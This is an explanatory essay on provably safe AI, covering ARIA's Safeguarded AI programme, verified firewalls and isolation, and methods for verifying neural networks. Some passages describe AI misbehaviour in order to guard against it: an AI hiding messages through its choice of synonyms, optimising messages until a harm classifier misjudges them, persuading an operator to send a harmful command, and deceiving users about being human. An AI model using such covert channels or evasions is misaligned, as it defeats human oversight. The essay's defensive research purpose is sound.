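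The reader of the advice is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by the set of things they might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This works for the grid, where millions of customers' choices add up to a fluctuation of at most 0.25 gigawatts, but not for one person reading a text. If the set includes everything the reader could physically do, then it includes poisoning a neighbour after reading a soup recipe, when the reader might not have done so otherwise, and no answer would ever pass. Excluding such cases requires a reliable theory of how people react to what they read. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a cautious but sound model of human psychology.

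Political advice is also hard to write a specification for. Suppose a candidate's staff ask for a message that will win over undecided voters. People disagree about whether such a message harms anyone if it works. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and that a developer can't know whose minds to model, because the text might end up in a speech, a social media post or an email to a stranger.

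We could train a neural network to recognise harmful messages and use it in the specification, which is level 4 in the framework. The theorem would then be that the network judges the message harmless. An AI system searching for persuasive messages that pass would tend to find ones the network misjudges. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Monitoring doesn't help much either, since the effects may appear only after the election, too late for a backup to prevent them.

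An AI could hide a message even in a correct answer, for instance through its choice of synonyms. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it can communicate at most one bit of its own choosing per question. If it could choose among 1,000 acceptable answers, it could convey about ten bits each time, and a hundred replies could hide a message of about 125 characters. The method suits a question like "What is the largest dose that this table allows for a 70-kilogram patient?", but almost none of the questions people ask a political adviser have a single correct answer.

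Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The approach suits domains that science understands well, where small errors don't grow out of control and the choices of individuals average out. Her examples are electricity grids and supply chains.

### Guarantees and estimates

So the two sides agree about chatbots but disagree about how much a proof is worth in domains like the grid. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and that nobody ships an engineered system with a guarantee about what it will do in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect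 software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Ammann responds that Dickson sets up a false choice between certainty and rough estimates. A proof can also establish that the chance of some event is at most 1%, given a cautious model. The grid's figure of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ can be proved in this way, but it depends on a failure rate and an assumption of independence, both of which are estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller takes 86,400 steps a day, so even if ε is one in a million, the formula gives a probability of only about 92% for the day. To reduce the daily risk from model error to 10⁻⁴, the engineers would need an ε of about one in a billion.

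The advocates also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down, where regulators and the public can challenge them. This seems right, and the grid example shows why it is useful, since anyone can see that the calculation assumes independent failures. Making assumptions explicit is a reason to build world models, though it doesn't make the assumptions true.

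Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more boldly, that AI systems would have to reliably carry out complicated plans to be a serious danger, and that if they can do so, it must be possible to build accurate enough world models. But a dangerous plan needs only one course of events that the AI can predict, while a safety proof has to cover every possible course of events. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

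A better reply to Dickson is that we can design new programs and machines so that their safety is easy to prove, even though no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with simple sensors, memory and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals tampering, and larger systems would combine these parts. Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* raises a more theoretical objection. It reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This result is about the worst cases, and designing systems to be easy to verify is a way to avoid them.

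Designing for verification works best for what a system does inside its own boundary. Suppose an AI agent with internet access sends an ordinary request to a hospital's server and triggers an unknown bug there. Ruling this out would require a world model that accurately describes every server the agent can reach.

Dickson also asks how we would know that the DNA synthesiser in front of us is the one the proof describes. Its wiring might differ, or somebody might have added a backdoor. Ammann suggests that hardware could use cryptography to identify itself and link itself to its certificate. A chip can do this fairly well, although its owner still has to trust the factory. But the chip can't easily detect that somebody has replaced the synthesiser's chemicals.

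Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but not much with models or the data they need, at least until it was far beyond human level. The prediction about proofs looks right so far, since proofs became much easier to produce without superhuman AI in every field. There is less evidence on models. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft them for experts to audit, much as they already draft code. Building models can also take work that a prover can't replace, such as interviews. One team in ARIA's programme, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

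### What ARIA did as AI improved

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. The 2024 plan divided it into tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to train controllers that are easy to verify, and applications in areas such as electricity and clinical trials. The larger political hope was that every major player would use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple argued that this could be in all their interests if gatekeepers could make such AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of its potential economic value along the way.

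The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the competition for the machine-learning part shortly before it closed. The competition was to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the skills the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

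ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, which could have funded controllers like the one for the grid. It had wanted to show that AI behind a gatekeeper was a much safer product than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explains that the plan had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that progress had proved this assumption wrong. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, gatekeepers protect only the people who choose to use them.

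Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In May 2026, in a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go to the tools. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead work to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A new funding call, open until 1 July, sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them. Grids and medical devices are still listed as later applications.

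ARIA's reasons for these changes matter for premise 7. AI systems had become good enough to do much of the technical work, which made the tools more promising but left less time to agree on rules for using them. ARIA did not report that world models had failed. Ammann also notes that as machines take over the proofs, people's trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. A large part of the new plan is therefore software that helps people write and question them. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

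### Verified barriers around an AI system

The programme's new focus is close to the second of the three goals, verified software around an AI system, and it needs much less of a world model. Dalrymple's leading idea in the 2025 interview was a verified firewall for the connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet.

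Suppose a control room sends commands to a pump at a waterworks. Each message carries a 128-bit code that depends on its content and a secret key, and the firewall at the pump discards any message whose code is wrong. We can state a useful theorem that no message reaches the pump unless its code is correct. The theorem covers every message an attacker could send, so nobody has to model the attacker's mind. A random guess at the code succeeds with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

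The theorem assumes that an attacker can't calculate the code without the key. Nobody has proved this for the codes in ordinary use, so engineers rely on experts having tried and failed to break them. That evidence is weaker than it used to be, since Claude has found weaknesses in cryptography that expert reviewers had missed. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the key. Still, these are a few clear assumptions about one device, while a guarantee about advice would need a theory of its readers.

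Isolation has similar strengths. A verified kernel can confine an AI system to a compartment with one permitted output, much as the helicopter in the HACMS programme confined its attackers. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals or capabilities, although timing leaks and hardware faults remain possible. The protection depends on the kind of output allowed. If the AI can only send a number to an infusion pump, `cap` prevents every rate above the limit, but if it can write text for people to read, the barrier lets through advice that nobody knows how to certify.

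Hardware offers more targets of this type. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a given place or for a limited time, or that their owners can shut down remotely. A synthesiser that rejects the sequences on a list has a clear specification and needs no simulation of a human body. But the list has to cover altered versions of known pathogens, and it can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

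Verified barriers can also be useful without an international agreement. A waterworks that installs the firewall is safer from every AI system, including those whose developers ignore safety. Ammann argues that securing infrastructure with such barriers would reduce the harm that a rogue AI, or a person with a powerful one, could do. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he says it is no substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks that relying on it instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

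A modest version of premise 7 holds for these barriers. People can state the properties, AI systems can increasingly prove them, and the barriers prevent real harm. They don't prevent harm that reaches people through legitimate channels. The firewall at the waterworks will block every forged command, but if an AI system persuades an operator to send a harmful command, the firewall will let it through, as specified, and the pump will carry it out.

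## Proving properties of neural networks themselves

To be sure that an AI system never persuades an operator to send a harmful command, we would need a theorem about what the system will say. This is the most demanding case of premise 7. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, so the theorem would have to be about a trained network.

### A short program full of numbers

A neural network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and often replaces a negative total with 0. Training sets all these numbers, which are the network's parameters. Suppose the AI that controls the infusion pump is a tiny network with two neurons, which turns a patient's pain score x into a rate. With Mathlib, Lean can express it in two definitions:

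```lean
def relu (t : ℚ) : ℚ := max 0 t

def net (x : ℚ) : ℚ := relu (2 * x - 1) - 2 * relu (x - 2)

theorem net_le (x : ℚ) (h : 1 ≤ x) : net x ≤ 3 := by
  unfold net relu
  have hb : x - 2 ≤ max 0 (x - 2) := le_max_right 0 (x - 2)
  rw [max_eq_right (by linarith : (0 : ℚ) ≤ 2 * x - 1)]
  linarith
```

The theorem is that the rate never exceeds 3 for any pain score of 1 or more.

A large language model has billions of parameters, but a few hundred lines of code can run it, and Lean can exactly define the arithmetic in that code. This makes a network easier to describe formally than a web browser.

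Properties of a neural network are hard to prove because nobody knows why the network works. A programmer who writes a loop has a reason to expect the right answer and can state it as a loop invariant. Training only adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good enough, so a prover has no such reason to start from.

Running a network on every possible input would establish a property without explaining why it holds, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), any verifier that only runs the model must check every input in the worst case. A practical verifier has to examine the network's internals, and it needs a set of inputs with a simple description.

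### Intervals in, intervals out

The usual method is bound propagation, which sends a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose the pain score is between 1 and 3. We can work out the range of each quantity from the ranges before it:

| Quantity | Range from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, a = max(0, 2x − 1) | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Second neuron, b = max(0, x − 2) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
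| Rate, a − 2b | −1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |

The ranges for the neurons are exact, but the range for the rate is too wide. The interval method gets 5 by combining the largest a with the smallest b. No pain score produces both, because a is largest when x is 3, and b is then 1. The method misses this because it ignores that a and b depend on the same x. If the pump's limit were 4, the network would be safe, but the interval method couldn't prove it.

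Keeping formulas in x instead of plain numbers gives a tighter bound. Since b is at least x − 2, the rate is at most (2x − 1) − 2(x − 2) = 3. The Lean proof above uses this argument. The CROWN family of methods does the same for large networks by putting a straight line above and below each neuron's output and combining the lines.

The lines are exact only for a neuron whose total is always positive or always negative. For any other neuron, a verifier can treat the positive and negative cases separately. This restores precision but can double the work with each neuron it splits, so fifty such neurons could need up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about 10¹⁵.

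Bounds also loosen with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimate. Suppose a layer replaces two values u and v with u + v and u − v (leaving out the step that removes negative values). Two such layers turn u and v into 2u and 2v. If both start between −1 and 1, they end between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. The computed range is then twice as wide as the true one, and this factor doubles with every further pair of layers, reaching 1,024 after 20 layers.

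### How large the verified networks are

The best measure of these tools is an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. This tool combines straight-line bounds with case splitting on a graphics card.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and its 18 tasks ranged from changing a single pixel of an image to changing all of them. But in the benchmark devoted to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the two networks had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They were limited to two or three layers to make them verifiable, and they classify about 60% of test images correctly.

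Developers of the strongest models generally don't publish their sizes, but the open 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. That is nearly 5,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and about 9 million times as many as the larger of the two small transformers.

Many of the tasks are also narrow. A typical one is to prove that a network still recognises one particular image if someone changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The proof covers only that image and those small changes to it. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately write of "properties" rather than "specifications". The distinction is useful because robustness to small changes is only a small part of what we want from an image classifier.

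One benchmark, safeNLP, comes closer to AI safety. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. safeNLP takes questions that ask this, adds generated variations with the same meaning, and uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, it constructs the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variations. The task is to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters recognises every point in the box as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

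This is a real theorem about language, but a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. The proof also covers neither the language model that produced the numbers nor the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot could recognise the question and still claim to be human.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Rounding makes this worse, because the tools usually reason about exact numbers, while a real network rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers on networks written as ordinary C code, with rounding included, and its largest examples have 170,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.

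### Shorter proofs from understanding

If we understood how a network worked, we might prove things about it with less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to try them all. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of them.

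Gross and colleagues worked out the method the networks had learned by examining their parameters. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers in the input hardly matters.

This understanding shortens the proof. Take the sequence 9, 4, 7, 2. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get it right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These all end in 2, contain a 9 and use at most one other number, either 4 or 7. A proof therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. More simplifications make the proof shorter still, at a price:

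| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Reduce to combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together and simplify the attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify several parts as far as possible | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are the same in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker because the proof must assume the worst case for everything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that when their explanation matched a network more closely, they could prove a better bound with a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks.

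The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless noise", small parts of the calculation that follow no pattern anyone can describe. The noise mostly cancels out in the real network, but a proof must assume it adds up unless it can show why it cancels. When they simplified three matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was worthless. Interval bounds become loose in the same way.

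Accuracy is also a weaker guarantee than safety requires. A network proven to be 95.3% accurate could still be wrong on up to about 787,000 sequences, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. The proof doesn't identify which sequences these are.

Later work has applied the method to networks that do modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that, there too, a more detailed explanation gave a better bound for the same length of proof. It says the main bottleneck was that people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. To address this, the paper shows how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features across many layers.

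The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They got meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. The crosscoder's features preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

Researchers often study which words a transformer attends to on a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) proves that such a finding still holds when the input changes slightly. This more modest result makes the finding more reliable but doesn't establish whether the model's output is safe.

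### Certificates that come out of training

Verification has worked better for networks that act as controllers, for example in a drone. A controller is often small, and engineers can write down what it should do. Instead of analysing every future step, they look for a certificate, a function of the system's state that rules out bad outcomes. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, covers several types, including these:

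- **A Lyapunov function** is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it gets smaller with every step. A system that has one settles at its target, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.
- **A barrier function** is negative or zero in every starting state and positive in every dangerous one, and no step takes it from one side to the other. It plays the same role as a loop invariant, or as the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz in the example of the power grid.

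The counterpart for systems with an element of chance is a supermartingale, a function that is never negative and whose average never rises from one step to the next. If it starts at 1 and is at least 10,000 in every dangerous state, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1 in 10,000, just as someone who enters a fair casino with £1 has at most that chance of ever holding £10,000. This would give a gatekeeper the kind of bound it needs. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) is part of a line of work on training networks to serve as such functions.

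People used to derive certificates by hand or by solving equations. Now the certificate can be a second network, which developers train alongside the controller by penalising both networks wherever the certificate's conditions fail. Training covers only a sample of states, so the conditions may fail at others. A verifier then checks the conditions for every state in a region, usually by bound propagation. If it finds a state where they fail, developers add it to the training data and repeat the process.

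The division of labour resembles that between an AI prover and Lean's kernel. Nobody has to trust the training, because a bad certificate fails the check. The check is much harder than the kernel's, though, because a verifier has to search a whole region for violations and may run out of time, while a kernel only follows a written proof.

The certificate also depends on a model of the system being controlled. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the controller, the Lyapunov function and the model of a small quadcopter have 275 parameters in total. The model is a network trained to imitate the quadcopter's equations of motion, so even a perfect proof applies only to that approximation. No comparable model exists for a chatbot, because nobody can define the state of a conversation, or say which states are dangerous, as precisely as an engineer can for a quadcopter.

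### One definition to run and to verify

Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, then export it to a file that a verifier can read. If the export handles the edges of an image differently from PyTorch, the verifier may prove something about a different network from the one people run. Premise 6 applies here too. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining networks in Lean, so developers can train a network, run it and prove theorems about it from the same definition.

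Outside programs can still find tight bounds, which is the hard part, and Lean then checks them. On 30 tasks with a network that classifies handwritten digits, interval bounds proved none and linear bounds calculated in Lean proved six. An outside program with tighter bounds settled 13, but those count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked the bounds.

TorchLean's exact arithmetic is slow. People can't use Lean's kernel to reason about the floating-point arithmetic of a real processor, so George and colleagues wrote an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python. The fast checks of the digit network use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which people have to trust, and TorchLean lists the code for graphics cards as a separate assumption. TorchLean brings the network that people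 verify closer to the one that runs, but it doesn't make larger networks verifiable.

### What a better prover can and can't add

AI provers can help with much of this work. Each rule for combining bounds needs a correctness proof only once for each type of operation, and that proof covers every network that uses the operation. This is ordinary mathematics, which AI systems now formalize well. AI could also propose certificates and write the proofs that Gross and colleagues had to write by hand. AI already writes good verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP, settling 3,108 tasks with no recorded wrong answers in the main track.

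However, a better prover can't find a short proof if none exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's noise cancels out. If so, a safety property could be true even though every proof of it is too long for any computer to write down. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted for a similar reason that provably safe general AI was feasible, except in a design that needs impossible amounts of computing.

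Even with unlimited computing power, we would need a formal statement to prove. Mathlib defines the zeta function in simpler terms, all the way down to the axioms, but nobody has defined deception this way. A rule that a model must never output a false sentence would forbid honest mistakes and fiction, while still allowing the model to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. It would also require a formal definition of truth for any English sentence.

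We could require instead that the model never assert what it believes to be false, but then we would have to define belief in terms of billions of parameters. Researchers can train a small classifier to guess from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, but a theorem that used this classifier would be only as reliable as its guesses. Harm is also hard to define, as the example of the political adviser showed. A prover can work out what a proposed definition implies, which may show that the definition is bad, but people have to decide what they mean by belief or harm.

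We can guarantee many properties of a model's output that we can state exactly without proving anything about the network. For example, to guarantee that a chatbot never reveals a certain password word for word, we can put a verified filter on its output, much as `cap` limits the pump. The filter works for a model of any size.

A proof about the network is most useful for properties that can't be checked from a single output. For example, the pump's AI should choose the same rate for two patients who differ only in their surnames. A filter that checks one rate at a time can't detect a violation. Version 2.0 of VNN-COMP's specification language can express such comparisons between runs of a network, and some of the new benchmarks use them.

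### Moving skills out of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to deploy verified code in place of the networks that learned the skills would avoid most of these difficulties.

The networks studied by Gross and colleagues show why replacing a network with a verified program is attractive. Once we know that a network finds the largest number by giving it the most attention, we can write a function that returns the largest number, prove it correct for lists of any length, and discard the network along with its noise and errors. We don't need to prove anything about the attention. The explanation of the network doesn't have to be perfect, because the proof concerns only the new function, and a wrong explanation would lead to a program that fails its specification.

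Automatic extraction has so far worked only on a small scale. Gross and colleagues cite work by Michaud and colleagues, who turned tiny recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, into programs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether part of a transformer makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program for every input in a stated range. Attempts to find suitable parts in trained models failed, so the researchers built a model they could verify.

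A more basic problem is that some skills may have no short program. Finding the largest number in a list has one, but recognising worry in a patient's voice may depend on thousands of weak clues, and a program that used them all could be little more than the network's parameters in another format. Such a program would be as hard to prove things about as the network. It would also need a specification, and for tone of voice the only one available may be a set of examples that people have labelled.

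The other route that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested, having a language model write the program and the proof, has advanced much further. When Claude wrote lean-zip, it put what it had learned about compression into readable code with a proof, so nobody had to understand how Claude worked. Progress in theorem proving has made this route far more practical since 2023. For the pump, a language model could turn published dosing guidelines into a verified program that pharmacists could read and correct.

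But Claude is a neural network, and its ability to write such programs is also learned. Nobody knows how to express that ability as ordinary code, and it is much of what people pay for. If companies deployed only the programs and kept the model that writes them isolated, the plan could work for tasks with clear specifications. In practice they deploy the model, because customers want help with tasks that nobody has specified yet.
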